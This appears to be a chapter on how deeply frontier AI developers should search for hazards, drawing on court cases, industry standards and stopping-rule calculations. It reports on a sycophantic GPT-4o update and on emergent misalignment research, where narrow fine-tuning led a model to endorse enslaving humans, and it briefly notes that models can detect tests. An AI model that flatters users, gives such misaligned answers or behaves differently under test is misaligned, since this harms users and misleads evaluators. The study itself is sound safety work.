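In *Chapman Chemical Co. v. Taylor*, the Arkansas Supreme Court (1949) considered a company's new weedkiller dust, which destroyed broad-leaved plants but spared rice. When a rice grower used it, the dust drifted onto cotton three-quarters of a mile away. The majority held the manufacturer responsible for the consequences, however unforeseeable. In a separate opinion, one judge argued that the manufacturer should have to make only "such tests as are reasonably necessary in the circumstances". He wrote that if the dust injured a single narrow-leaved plant somewhere in the world, the majority's view would make the company liable for not testing that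 plant, even if it had tested ten thousand others.

That is a good argument against unlimited testing, but it doesn't quite fit the facts. The judge also noted that farmers had used many other dusts for a quarter of a century and none had drifted more than a few rods (a rod is about five metres). He would have let a jury decide whether the company could assume that this one would behave the same way. But drift was a much more obvious thing to test than the ten-thousand-and-first plant, because the company would have needed only one kind of trial to check it and every customer who spread the dust from an aeroplane would run into the problem.

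A Canadian court recently acquitted the city of Greater Sudbury, whose search for hazards had missed an underground chamber. The city had hired a contractor, C.K. Construction, to restore old flour mill silos. In 2022 a wheel of a raised work platform broke through a concrete slab hidden under the soil and fell into the chamber, seriously injuring a worker. The city had searched its archives and found no record of the chamber. It had also walked part of the site with the contractor, but thick vegetation and discarded needles prevented a full inspection.

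The trial judge found these efforts "perfunctory and clearly inadequate" and said that "other steps were available" (Nair, *Do you know what you don't know?*). In 2026 Justice Cornell of the Ontario Superior Court overturned the conviction. The city had to prove that it had taken all reasonable care, but he held that a court cannot reject this defence by speculating about steps that nobody had established in evidence. Hicks Morley's *Ontario Superior Court Provides Guidance on Navigating Due Diligence Under OHSA* (2026) explains that even a full walk would not have revealed the chamber, because the slab looked unremarkable and lay under topsoil.

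When asked on appeal what else the city should have done, the prosecution suggested scanning the ground with lasers and then, when told that vegetation would have blocked the scan, digging up the site. Cornell replied that these ideas "simply serve to reinforce" that the city had made all reasonable efforts, according to The Safety Mag's *Ontario court overturns Sudbury's workplace safety convictions in fatal-risk crane collapse case*.

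His reasoning leaves one gap. The contractor's job included clearing the vegetation, and somebody could have examined the ground again afterwards, before anyone drove a heavy platform over it. Cornell treated the ground conditions as the contractor's responsibility, but a frontier developer usually has no such contractor. So if an obstacle prevents it from running a test at one stage, it should normally run the test once the obstacle is gone.

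### Five questions about a missed hazard

These cases come from different legal systems and apply different rules, so no court has adopted them as a single test. Together, though, they suggest what a critic must establish before concluding that a missed hazard shows an unreasonably limited search:

1. Did a method exist that could reveal a hazard of this kind?
2. Was it available to the developer at the time?
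3. Would it probably have found the hazard?
4. Was its cost not grossly disproportionate to the expected benefit?
5. Do the answers hold up without knowledge gained from the accident?

Sometimes no existing method could have found the hazard. The heart drug practolol damaged patients' eyes and skin, and a scientist writing in *Nature* in 1982 concluded that no known laboratory procedure would have predicted this, even with hindsight. Nobody can fault a company for omitting a test that has not been invented, unless section 6's duty of research includes developing new tests. Where a method does exist, the critic should name it, as the judge required in Esso. The developer should then have to explain why it did not use the method, because it knows its own tests and costs best.

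Whether a method was available depends on who was searching. A chemical manufacturer could have found a warning in an obscure journal, but the Court of Appeal did not expect an anaesthetist to know the advice in two American publications. A developer with hundreds of researchers can't argue that it had no one able to run a published test.

A missed hazard shows that the search was too limited only if the omitted method would *probably* have found it. But a developer may still be at fault for omitting a method that would probably have missed the hazard. If a £50,000 test has a 30 per cent chance of finding a hazard that endangers thousands of people, the developer should very likely run it. Skipping the test is a mistake even if the hazard doesn't exist, and discovering the hazard later adds little to the case against the developer.

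Cost and hindsight are hard to separate, because hindsight makes searches look cheaper than they were. Suppose that a developer could have run 500 different tests, each costing £50,000 and each equally promising, and that exactly one would have revealed the hazard. After an accident, a critic can point to that one and say that £50,000 would have prevented it. Beforehand, the developer had no way of picking it out. Running the tests one after another in random order, it would on average have spent about £12.5 million before finding the hazard. If it had stopped after 50 tests, its chance of success would have been one in ten. (The other tests might have found other hazards, which is a reason to run more of them.)

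If an earlier paper or an odd remark from a tester had narrowed the list to ten, the average cost would fall to £275,000. Clues like these distinguish Esso from Roe. Before the explosion, Esso's own procedures, its parent's instructions and four years of budgets all pointed to the study it omitted. The best protection against hindsight is to rely on documents written before the event and give little weight to later claims that the hazard was obvious.

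### The sycophantic version of GPT-4o

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind its chatbot ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning that it told users what they wanted to hear. OpenAI said that it flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. The company acknowledged that this could endanger users' mental health and encourage risky behaviour. It began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

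OpenAI published a detailed explanation on 2 May. Before the release, it had run its usual automated tests and let a small number of users try the model, and both sets of results looked good. None of the tests it used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. Its researchers were studying related problems, such as users' emotional reliance on the model, but that work was not yet part of the release process. Some of its expert testers had said the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because the trial users liked it, and later described this as the wrong call.

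Researchers at Anthropic had published tests for sycophancy in 2022. In 2023 Sharma, Tong and colleagues, also mostly at Anthropic, reported sycophantic behaviour in five leading AI assistants, two of them made by OpenAI. They also found that people comparing answers often prefer the one that matches their own views. The April update added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so OpenAI had reason to think that it might increase sycophancy. The company already knew about the hazard, since OpenAI's published rules for its models already prohibited sycophancy. It could have adapted a published test at a trivial cost compared with that of developing the model.

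It is less certain that such a test would have found the problem. Many published tests checked whether a model would abandon a correct answer when the user disagreed, or praise an argument more warmly if the user claimed to have written it. A model can pass these and still encourage someone's worst ideas over a long, emotional conversation. But the April version's flattery was obvious. Users were complaining publicly within a couple of days, so a modest set of conversations written to elicit flattery would probably have exposed the problem.

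OpenAI's search was clearly too limited, because the company had prohibited sycophancy in writing and then released an update without testing for it. The evidence for this conclusion was all on record before 25 April, so it does not depend on the company's apology, which was made with hindsight, or on the sycophancy tests it added later.

OpenAI's treatment of the testers' remarks is more open to dispute. The testers had not identified sycophancy, though some were worried about changes in tone and style. A company that stopped every release that felt slightly off to somebody would release very little. OpenAI also had favourable evidence, but it came largely from users' approval, which a flattering model would be expected to win. The remarks might not have justified cancelling the update, but they did justify spending a few days finding out what the testers had noticed, and OpenAI would have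 lost little by delaying a routine update that long. The team at Longford made a similar mistake when it noticed the spillover of cold liquid and dismissed it.

The harm was arguably modest because OpenAI withdrew the version so quickly, and modest harm would justify less searching. That would matter if the missing test had been expensive, but it is a weak reason for omitting a cheap one, particularly when hundreds of millions of people were using the product.

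### The discovery of emergent misalignment

In February 2025 Betley, Tan and colleagues, a group of mostly independent and academic researchers, reported a stranger hazard. They used OpenAI's commercial fine-tuning service to train GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw, without mentioning the flaw. The researchers then asked the model questions unrelated to programming. On a selected set of these questions, it gave misaligned answers about 20 per cent of the time, while the original model never did. Some answers said that AI should enslave humans, and others gave users dangerous advice. The researchers called this emergent misalignment, because training the model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour had made it behave badly in general.

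The effect disappeared when the researchers changed the examples so that the user asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class. The model seems to have learned from the apparent intention behind the code as well as from the code itself.

OpenAI could easily have run this experiment. The method was available to any paying customer and cost little. Once someone had trained the model and chosen the questions to ask it, the effect was hard to miss, because at a rate of 20 per cent, ten independent attempts have about an 89 per cent chance of producing at least one misaligned answer. On a quick reading of the first four questions, OpenAI's search was too limited.

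That reading is unfair because it relies on hindsight. The experiment combines an unusual set of training data with questions on unrelated subjects, and before 2025 there was little reason to choose this combination over thousands of others. The researchers came across the effect while working on a different project. Before publishing, they asked other researchers to rate how surprising each finding on a list of possible findings would be, and the respondents rated the real results as highly surprising. A developer could hardly have been expected to predict a result that specialists found surprising when they read it.

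A critic could answer by describing the hazard more broadly. In 2023 Qi, Zeng and colleagues had shown that fine-tuning on ten harmful examples, for less than 20 US cents, could undermine the refusal training of an earlier OpenAI model. Even harmless training data weakened it somewhat. A company that sells fine-tuning therefore had good reason to check what else changes when customers train its models. The weedkiller company faced a similar criticism for assuming that its new dust would drift no further than the old ones.

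But the 2023 finding gave developers reason to test specifically whether a fine-tuned model now complies with harmful requests. The models trained on insecure code still refused most of these requests, so that test would probably have missed the problem. To find it, a developer would have needed to train models on several kinds of subtly bad data and then hold open-ended conversations with them. A very thorough developer might have done so. On balance, a developer's failure to find emergent misalignment before February 2025 does not show that its search was unreasonably limited, though someone who expects a seller of fine-tuning to study its side effects in depth could reasonably disagree.

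The answer changed once the finding was published, much as it did for anaesthetists after the 1951 textbook. By June 2025, OpenAI's researchers had reproduced the effect with other kinds of bad training data and found that a little further training on good examples could reverse it. From then on, a developer that offered fine-tuning could read about the hazard, test for it cheaply and probably fix it. One that still did not test for it would be in much the same position as BDH, except that the warning was a few months old and was about its own kind of product.

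## How other industries set the depth of hazard studies

Several industries set in advance how much a company must search for hazards, so that it knows when it may stop, whereas courts decide whether a search was large enough after something has gone wrong. Drug regulators set the number of people who should take a drug before approval, and the EU requires more tests of a chemical as its tonnage rises. Aviation authorities base the amount of work on the worst effect a fault could have. Chemical plants follow a procedure that ends when a team has gone through the whole design, and makers of automated cars set a target for the hazards they have not found. All these rules rely on facts about the industry, and only some of those facts are true of frontier AI.

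### Patients and tonnes

In the 1990s, regulators in Europe, Japan and the United States agreed on how many people should take a new drug before approval. The European Medicines Agency's *ICH Topic E 1 Population Exposure* (1995) covers drugs that people take for more than six months for conditions that aren't life-threatening. It recommends that about 1,500 people take the drug in total, many of them only briefly, with 300 to 600 taking it for six months and 100 for a year.

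If a side effect affects one patient in 1,000, the chance that at least one of 1,500 patients has it is 1 − 0.999¹⁵⁰⁰, or about 78 per cent. If it affects one in 10,000, the chance falls to 14 per cent. The guideline therefore does not require companies to characterise effects rarer than one in 1,000. It provides much weaker evidence about slow effects. If none of the 100 patients followed for a year has a serious reaction, the company can be reasonably sure only that the true one-year rate is no higher than 3 per cent.

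A drug that meets the guideline can therefore still do a lot of harm. If two million people take a drug that causes liver failure in one in 10,000, 200 people will suffer it, though the trials would most likely have shown no cases. Regulators accept this partly because the search continues after approval. Japan allowed as few as 500 patients because it required companies to monitor drugs already on the market.

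The numbers rise when there is a specific reason to worry, such as a delayed effect in animals or in a related drug. They may also rise when the drug's benefit is small or uncertain. Frontier developers often argue that delay deprives people of a useful model. By the same reasoning, an update that adds little should get more testing before release.

Practice is looser than the guideline. *Safety population size and duration of exposure prior to approval* (Bouwman, Leufkens and colleagues, 2026) examined 498 medicines that the EU approved between 2011 and 2023. The median number of people studied was 1,787 for ordinary medicines and 333 for those that treat rare diseases. Across all the medicines, the median fell from about 1,900 in 2011 to generally below 900 from 2017. Only 54 per cent of ordinary medicines for long-term use demonstrably met the six-month figure, although for another 37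 per cent the public reports did not give the number. Bouwman and colleagues also criticised the guideline for not explaining its thresholds, although the 3 per cent figure explains one of them.

Drug trials can estimate how often a side effect occurs by counting patients because every tablet is the same and one patient's side effect does not spread to others. A developer can likewise freeze a version of its model, and a test conversation costs far less than enrolling a patient. Suppose an AI agent wrongly deletes files in one task out of 10,000. A test of 1,500 tasks would probably miss this, but a test of 30,000 would have a 95 per cent chance of catching it, and a developer can automate most of the work. Frontier developers should be able to detect accidents of this sort at rates much lower than one in 1,000. However, they replace their models every few months and have to restart the count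 each time.

The method fails for deliberate misuse. If only one prompt in 100,000 gets past a model's safeguards, whoever finds it can post it online for anyone to use, so the failure rate in testing is a poor guide to the failure rate a week later.

The EU's chemicals law, *Regulation (EC) No 1907/2006* (2006), known as REACH, ties testing to the scale of production. reachonline.eu's *Article 12* lists thresholds of 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 tonnes a year for each manufacturer or importer. At the lowest, a company must supply basic information about the substance's properties and toxicity, with a lighter version for some older substances. Each higher threshold adds requirements, such as a 90-day study in rodents at 100 tonnes. A company that reaches a new threshold must immediately tell the EU's chemicals agency what further information it needs. At the top two thresholds, it only has to submit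 proposals for the extra tests, so production can grow before the results arrive.

Tonnage is a crude measure, since a few kilograms of one substance can be more dangerous than a shipload of another. But it is easy to count, and it gives a company that starts small a reason to search for hazards again as its sales grow. Developers know how many users they have, so a similar rule could require further testing at a million users and again at a hundred million. This would suit harms that grow with use, such as bad medical advice. It would not help with a model that only the developer's own staff can use, or one that a thief copies, because a single user may be enough to cause the worst harm.

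### The worst that a fault could do

Aviation sets the depth of study by how severe the effects of a failure could be. The main standard for aircraft software, DO-178C, has five levels, based on the worst effect that faulty software could have on the aircraft. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) accepts the standard as one way of meeting its rules. Under the FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), a company that uses the standard should satisfy every objective for its software's level. *DO-178C Guidance*, by Rapita Systems, which sells testing tools, gives the number of objectives at each level. The tolerated failure rates below come from the FAA's *AC 25.1309-1B*, which covers aircraft systems as a whole, and apply to system failures from any cause.

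| Level | Worst effect | Tolerated rate per flight hour | Software objectives |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: several deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion or less | 71 |
| B | Hazardous: serious or fatal injuries to a few people | About 1 in 10 million or less | 69 |
| C | Major: much smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 or less | 62 |
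| D | Minor: slightly smaller safety margins or some discomfort | About 1 in 1,000 or less | 26 |
| E | No effect on safety | No limit | 0 |

The number of objectives hardly changes between Levels C and A, but the work gets harder. For example, a piece of code might sound an alarm if the aircraft is low and its wheels are up. At Level C, the tests must run every instruction, so one test that sets off the alarm is enough. Level B also requires a test in which the alarm stays silent. At Level A, the tests must show that each condition can by itself change whether the alarm sounds, which takes three tests: low with the wheels up, low with the wheels down, and high with the wheels up.

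These tests don't look for new hazards. Holloway and Graydon (2018) reconstructed the standard's reasoning for the FAA in *Explicate '78*, and stressed that a separate safety process assigns the level and works out what the software has to do to keep the aircraft safe. Following DO-178C then provides evidence that the code meets those requirements. If the safety process overlooks a hazard, the software can satisfy all 71 objectives and still be dangerous. Frontier developers could not copy the objectives, because nobody writes a full list of requirements for a general-purpose model and then traces each one to a part of the network. They could, however, adopt the practice of doing more work where the possible harm is worse.

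Even that needs some adapting for frontier AI. An engineer knows what harm the failure of a landing-gear controller could cause before anyone writes the software, because the controller has one function. A frontier model has no fixed function, and its developer learns how much damage it could do largely by searching for hazards, which is the very search the rule is supposed to set the size of. If the developer assumed the worst until tests showed otherwise, every frontier model would start at Level A, and the scale would no longer help anyone decide which models need more work.

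Assigning levels to uses of a model would be more practical. The FAA lets a company reuse old software in a new aircraft, but if the new use requires a higher level than the old one, the company must first bring the software up to that level. Likewise, testing a model as a chatbot would not be enough if the same model were to run a power station's controls.

The FAA also allows a lighter analysis for a system that closely resembles one with a good service record. The applicant has to identify the differences and explain why the old record is still relevant. When a company modifies approved software, it must work out what the change affects and what it needs to check again. Frontier developers have less justification for reasoning this way about updates, because research on emergent misalignment showed that narrow fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour in unrelated areas. Until developers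 can predict such side effects, they should repeat their broad tests even after a small amount of extra training, since it may still change behaviour a lot.

Holloway and Graydon report that the committee that revised the standard agreed that nearly all the objectives were necessary, but agreed little on why, and even less on why each belonged at a particular level. An industry can evidently use such a scale for decades without a shared theory of it, which is encouraging for anyone who wants a similar scale for AI soon. But people in aviation have had millions of flights in which to notice if the levels were badly wrong, and nobody can calibrate a scale for AI catastrophes that way.

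British regulators of dangerous chemical sites have used severity and likelihood together to set the depth of hazard studies. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, since withdrawn, was for inspectors assessing the safety reports of sites that could have a major accident. The closer a site's risk was to the intolerable level, the deeper the study had to be, and so did the operator's case that it had done everything reasonably practicable. A low-risk site could describe its hazards in words, while one near the intolerable level needed a full calculation of how often accidents would happen and whom they would kill.

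This rule has the same circularity as a severity scale for AI, since operators must estimate a site's risk before they know how carefully to estimate it. To deal with this, HSE had its specialists build two quick methods for roughly estimating how many people a site might kill and how often. Inspectors used the result to decide how thorough a study to demand. The full calculation took a lot of time and skill, and operators had been reluctant to do it.

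Frontier developers could easily adopt this two-stage approach. A team could run crude tests on a hundred subjects, then study in depth those where the model did surprisingly well. For example, testing whether a model can match twenty anonymous posts to a list of possible authors would take an afternoon, and a high score might justify the full week of tests. But a crude test can give false reassurance, so developers should give a low score less weight when the possible harm is very large.

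Britain's nuclear regulator also expects the depth of a safety case to match the size of the hazard, and it adds a cut-off based on frequency. Designers can generally leave a fault inside the plant out of their main analysis if they expect it to occur less than about once in 100,000 years, but they must study severe accidents separately. They can estimate such frequencies because they have decades of records of pump and valve failures. An AI developer that estimated that its model would help start an epidemic once in 100,000 years would have no comparable records to support that estimate.

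Drawing on their work as consultants to hazardous sites, Rushton and Finch (2018) reported in *Experiences in ALARP Demonstration* that there was "still much debate" about how long the operator's case should be. In the shortest version, the operator states that relevant good practice covers the whole activity and that the site follows it, while in the longest, the operator goes through the further measures the site could take and justifies each rejection. Frontier developers can rarely use the short version because their industry has little settled practice.

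### Going through the whole design

Prescribing a method avoids the need to estimate the risk first. American workplace law requires plants that hold large amounts of certain dangerous chemicals to analyse their hazards by HAZOP or another recognised method. The team must include someone who knows the method and someone who has worked with the process. The company must update the analysis at least every five years. The law does not specify how many hazards the team should find.

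A HAZOP has a natural end because a plant has a finite set of drawings. Suppose a team divides a small plant into 60 sections, considers five conditions in each, such as flow and temperature, and applies five guide words to each condition. That gives 1,500 combinations, some of them meaningless, such as "reverse temperature". If half are worth discussing, for four minutes each, the study takes 50 hours. A manager can budget for this, and an inspector can see from the records whether the team skipped a section, which is why Esso's failure at Longford was so easy to prove.

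A HAZOP team can work through all the drawings and still miss hazards. The study usually considers one deviation at a time, so it can overlook accidents that need two. It also depends on the team members' knowledge, as Esso's expert witness argued. Good figures on the share of hazards that a HAZOP finds are scarce, because nobody has a complete list of hazards to compare its findings with. Counting later accidents leaves out hazards that have not yet caused one.

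A European project called ASSURANCE, which reported in 2002, had seven teams analyse the risks of the same ammonia store. Their estimates of how often the same accidents would happen differed widely. Teams that ranked accidents by probability and teams that looked mainly at consequences could reach completely different conclusions about which accidents mattered most. The project compared whole risk analyses, so it does not measure how complete a HAZOP is. But it suggests that a regulator who prescribes a method should not expect every team to reach the same answer, even if the teams are experienced and the equipment is familiar.

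A HAZOP also needs a statement of what each part of the system is meant to do, because it looks for deviations from that intent. No such statement exists for the inside of a neural network, but there often is one for the system around it, such as an agent's tools and permissions.

The guide words can also help find hazards in a model's behaviour. A team that applied "more" to "agrees with the user" would have identified sycophancy within minutes, and might have noticed that OpenAI had no test for it. "As well as", another standard guide word, would have led the team to ask what else changes when a customer fine-tunes a model. Answering would still have required an experiment that hardly anyone had thought of. For a model, a HAZOP is much better at listing tests than at predicting their results, whereas a chemical engineer can often work out on the spot what happens when a valve sticks.

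For this reason, a prescribed method is a sensible minimum for frontier developers. It costs little compared with training a model, and its records make omissions easy to see. Treating it as a maximum would be dangerous, because a developer could complete the worksheet and claim to have finished even though the model had an ability the worksheet didn't cover.

### A target for hazards that nobody has listed

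In 2022 the International Organization for Standardization published ISO 21448, a standard for automated cars that deals directly with unlisted hazards. It covers harm that occurs although nothing has broken. A camera can work perfectly while the software mistakes the side of a white lorry for the sky. The standard divides driving situations into four groups, according to whether they are hazardous and whether the manufacturer knows about them. The manufacturer has to make the known hazardous situations safe enough, and then show that the unknown ones pose an acceptably small risk.

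A manufacturer cannot deliberately test situations it hasn't thought of, so it drives in realistic conditions and waits for them to turn up. It first decides how much harm is acceptable, then derives a validation target from that, such as a number of hours of driving without a dangerous mistake. The standard does not set one target for all manufacturers.

Suppose a manufacturer will accept one injury in ten million hours of driving from cars that brake for no reason. Usually nobody is close behind, or the driver behind stops in time, so only one false braking in 500 injures anyone. The manufacturer can therefore accept one false braking every 20,000 hours. To be 95 per cent confident that the system does no worse, it needs about 60,000 hours of driving without a false braking. Testing the injury rate directly would take about 30 million hours without an injury.

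The target can be impractical to meet without a frequent warning event of this kind. Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, calculated in 2016 that automated cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that they killed no more people per mile than human drivers did. A hundred cars driving day and night would take about twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

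The target is attractive for AI because it covers hazards without anyone having to name them. A developer could let an agent work on a large, realistic sample of tasks and have reviewers look for anything harmful, whatever its cause. This would be a good way to find the ordinary failures of an agent that handles files or email. It would also give the search a definite stopping point.

But the car maker relies on being able to recognise a dangerous mistake. Braking in the middle of an empty road is plainly a mistake, whereas a model may help a stalker by giving a polite and accurate answer to an innocent-looking question. The car maker also relies on test roads being like other roads. Once a model is on sale, people use it in ways that no sample of tasks covered, and some work hard to make it misbehave. Models can also sometimes detect tests and behave differently during them.

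The figure of one in 500 is even harder to replace. Car makers can estimate it from traffic and crash data. A frontier developer might count how often an agent uses a password without permission, which is a plausible warning event for something much worse. But nobody knows whether one such episode in a thousand or one in a billion leads to disaster, so the developer cannot work back from an acceptable number of disasters to an acceptable number of episodes. It can still set a target, as long as it admits that the number is a judgement.

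### The missing scale for frontier AI

Barrett, Fox and colleagues pointed out in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) that DO-178C and a similar standard for car electronics can define how much rigour a given level of risk requires. Frontier AI had no such standard, they wrote, so developers had to decide for themselves "how much safety assurance is enough". The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, includes the principle that scrutiny should be proportionate to the risk, but it does not define a scale of levels with a set amount of testing at each. No public standard appears to have done so since.

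Barrett and colleagues also tried putting numbers on confidence, which might have provided a stopping rule that needed no scale. They took a small piece of an argument that a model could not help with cyberattacks. It had seven parts, all of which had to be true. To be 95 per cent confident in the conclusion, a developer would need about 99.3 per cent confidence in each part, because 0.993⁷ is roughly 0.95. They doubted that anyone could justify such figures for parts that depended on judgements about the future. A full argument would be much longer, and with 50 independent parts at 99.3 per cent each, confidence in the conclusion would fall to about 70 per cent. Several separate arguments for the same conclusion might raise that confidence, but this remains an open question.

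A standard written now could do harm if it locked in the wrong requirements. The drug guideline has not changed since 1995, but methods for testing AI models can go out of date within a year. If a standard required a list of tests, every developer would soon pass them, and a developer that missed a hazard could defend itself by saying it had run them all.

It is safer for a standard to fix when a developer must look harder. The standard could require a structured study of the system around the model and a crude test in every listed subject, with a deeper study wherever the crude test gave cause for concern or the possible harm was catastrophic. It could require the developer to write down before testing how many clean runs it would accept as enough for each kind of accident. The developer would reopen the study after further training, new tools or a tenfold rise in users, much as happens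 when a chemical reaches the next tonnage threshold. Someone would still have to decide how deep the deeper study should go, which requires the developer to compare the cost of more testing with what it might find.

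## Weighing the cost of more searching against its expected benefit

Nobody knows beforehand whether a week of red-teaming will find anything. To weigh the expected benefit of that week against its cost, as Edwards requires, a developer needs to estimate the value of information it does not yet have.

### Pricing a test before anyone has run it

The value of information is the expected improvement in a decision from learning something before making it. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems*, a paper in decision analysis, gives one common definition as the most one should pay to learn the answer. To calculate it, a developer first works out the expected cost of its best choice on present knowledge. It then works out the best choice after each possible test result and averages the expected costs of those choices, weighted by how likely each result is. The value of the test is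 the first figure minus the second.

In the example of the model that might unmask anonymous writers, the test cut the expected cost from £1 million to £600,000, so it was worth £400,000. Suppose instead that the safeguard costs £5 million rather than £2 million. It would still remove only £4 million of expected harm, so on a plain balance of cost and benefit, the developer would not install it even if it knew of the ability, and the test would be worth nothing. But £5 million is not grossly more than £4 million, so under the Edwards test a developer that knew of the ability would have to install the safeguard. With a disproportion factor of 3, the £4 million counts as £12 million, which exceeds the cost of the safeguard by £7 million. The test has a one in five chance of finding the ability, so it is worth £1.4 million. The developer therefore has to apply the factor to the safeguards that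 a test might lead to, as well as to the test itself.

A developer could also make a test worthless by resolving to release the model whatever the result. So that it cannot escape its duty to test this way, the calculation should assume that the developer will do what the standard requires once it knows the result.

### The weld study

*Is Your Model Risk ALARP?* (Di Francesco, Forest and colleagues, 2025) applied value-of-information analysis to an AI system that inspects welds. The team, which included HSE staff and researchers at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, trained a neural network to classify X-ray images of welds as undamaged, cracked, porous or lacking penetration (missing weld metal in the joint). They then compared three options: having an inspector examine every image at £350 each, relying on the network alone, or having the inspector examine only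 the images that the network marked as cracked or lacking penetration.

The network classified 231 of 246 test images correctly, but it passed nine damaged welds as undamaged. It recognised all 60 welds that lacked penetration. Even for welds with this defect, using the inspector had an expected cost of £3,350 per weld including repairs, compared with about £4,500 for the network. On the study's assumptions, even after 60 correct answers there was about a one in 64 chance that the network would pass the next such weld as undamaged, and a failure would cost nearly £100,000 on average.

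The researchers then calculated what further testing of the network would be worth. For a project with 100 images of welds lacking penetration, it was worth up to £5,107. That figure assumes testing would reveal the network's reliability perfectly, so any real test would be worth less. For undamaged welds, further testing was worth nothing, although the network had misjudged five of them, because the mixed method was so much cheaper there that no likely result would have changed the choice. Di Francesco and colleagues concluded that testing should go where it would most improve decisions, which is not always where people are most uncertain. Similarly, a developer that has already decided to keep a model off the market because of its hacking ability gains little by measuring that ability again.

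The formula applies to red-teaming better than the £5,107 figure does. The study assumed that inspectors never make mistakes, so further testing could only show that these welds could safely go without inspection. The £5,107 is therefore a saving on inspection, not a reduction in risk. Under HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist*, such savings reduce the cost of a measure but do not count as safety benefits, so a disproportion factor would not apply to them. By contrast, a frontier developer usually plans to take the cheaper course, which is to release the model, and a test might show that it needs the more expensive one.

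The study also treated further testing as unnecessary once it cost more than it was worth. Where the benefit is safety, Edwards requires the developer to keep testing past that point.

### When to stop an unsuccessful search

In a hypothetical example, a developer believes there is a 1 per cent chance that its model has a particular serious hazard. If the hazard exists, a team finds it at a rate of 0.05 a week, so the chance of still having missed it after *n* weeks is e^(−0.05*n*). That is 95 per cent after one week and 61 per cent after ten. Finding the hazard averts a loss of $1 billion, and each week of the team's work costs $100,000.

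The first week is worth roughly 1 per cent × 0.05 × $1 billion, or $500,000, which is five times its cost. If the team finds nothing, the hazard becomes a little less likely, and the next week is worth a little less. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the chance that the hazard exists after *n* empty weeks:

*p* = 0.01e^(−0.05*n*) ÷ (0.01e^(−0.05*n*) + 0.99)

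The numerator is the chance that the hazard exists and the team has missed it. The denominator is that chance plus the chance that the hazard does not exist.

Another week of searching stops being worth its cost when *p* × 0.05 × $1 billion falls to $100,000, which happens when *p* is 0.2 per cent, or odds of 1 to 499. The odds of the hazard start at 1 to 99, and *n* weeks of searching without finding it multiply them by e^(−0.05*n*). The odds must therefore shrink by a factor of 499 ÷ 99, or about 5.04, which takes ln(5.04) ÷ 0.05, or about 32 weeks.

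With a disproportion factor of 10, the developer must continue until a week costs ten times what it is worth. The stopping chance falls to 0.02 per cent, or odds of 1 to 4,999, and the search takes ln(50.5) ÷ 0.05, or about 78 weeks. In general:

*n* = ln(starting odds ÷ stopping odds) ÷ find rate

stopping chance = cost of a week ÷ (disproportion factor × find rate × loss averted)

Making the factor ten times larger adds about 46 weeks and $4.6 million to the search, rather than making it ten times longer. Each week of searching that finds nothing removes about 5 per cent of the remaining odds, so reducing them tenfold takes ln(10) ÷ 0.05, or about 46 weeks, wherever they start. Errors in the other figures also change the length of the search less than one might expect. Doubling the loss adds only 14 weeks. If repairing the hazard would cost $200 million, so that finding it saved only $800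 million, the search would be four or five weeks shorter.

When the starting chance is low, however, the factor can decide whether the developer has to search at all. At 0.1 per cent, the first week is worth about $50,000, half its cost, so the plain balance requires no search, while the factor of 10 requires about 32 weeks. This table gives the number of team-weeks for other starting chances:

| Starting chance | Plain balance | Factor of 3 | Factor of 10 |
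|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80 | 102 | 126 |
| 1% | 32 | 54 | 78 |
| 0.1% | 0 | 8 | 32 |
| 0.01% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The factors in the table come from British practice. In evidence to the 1987 public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station, HSE suggested a factor of up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high ones. In its checklist, HSE works through the example of a chemical plant explosion that would kill 20 people, and considers a factor above 10 unlikely even in that case.

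The stopping rule takes only the next week of searching into account. *Monotone Stopping Rule Problems*, a chapter of a mathematics text, shows that this is the best policy if, once the rule calls for stopping, it would keep doing so whatever happened next. The example meets this condition because each week in which nothing is found makes the next one less valuable. Some real searches don't meet it. If a team needs ten weeks to build a simulated laboratory before it can test anything, the first week by itself is worth nothing, yet the ten weeks of building and 32 of testing would together cost $4.2 million and avert an expected $8 million in harm. The developer should compare the total cost of such work with its total expected benefit.

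A developer should judge each further week of searching separately, because judging the entire search as one block can make too much searching look proportionate. A search of 1,000 weeks would cost $100 million and avert an expected loss of almost $10 million, so with a factor of 10 it would look just about proportionate. HSE's guidance compares each option with the present situation, which changes as the search goes on. After 78 weeks without finding the hazard, there is a 0.02 per cent chance that the model has it, and the 79th week is a new option that the developer can decline.

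A developer also has to choose where to look. *A Problem in Optimal Search and Stop* considers an object hidden in one of several boxes. If the reward for finding it is the same in each box, the best strategy at each point is either to search the box with the highest chance of a find per pound spent or to stop. Suppose the hazard is in either the model's knowledge of biology or its hacking, biology is two and a half times as likely, and the two are equally easy to test at the same cost. The team should start with biology. If it finds nothing after about 18 weeks, the two are equally likely, and it should then divide its effort between them.

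### The starting chance and the find rate

There is no agreed starting estimate of how likely an unidentified hazard is, and developers' usual records don't help much in making one. Engineers normally describe a risk by its likelihood and severity, but *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) observes that frontier developers mostly use capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that trigger particular safeguards. These thresholds are not tied to specific accidents, which makes it harder to work out how much any measure is worth. A developer may have a policy for what to do if a model passes a certain hacking test without ever having estimated how likely that is or how much harm would follow.

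A wrong starting probability can also lead searchers to look in the wrong place. *The true detection probability versus the subjective detection probability* (Hong, 2026) gives examples of search plans that are optimal according to the searcher's beliefs but not actually optimal.

A company can estimate the chance that its tests have missed a serious hazard in a new model by counting past misses. If its tests missed a serious hazard in two of its last 20 models, it could start from about 10 per cent for the next one. This estimate is crude and probably too low, because new models are more capable than old ones and some hazards in the old ones may still be undiscovered.

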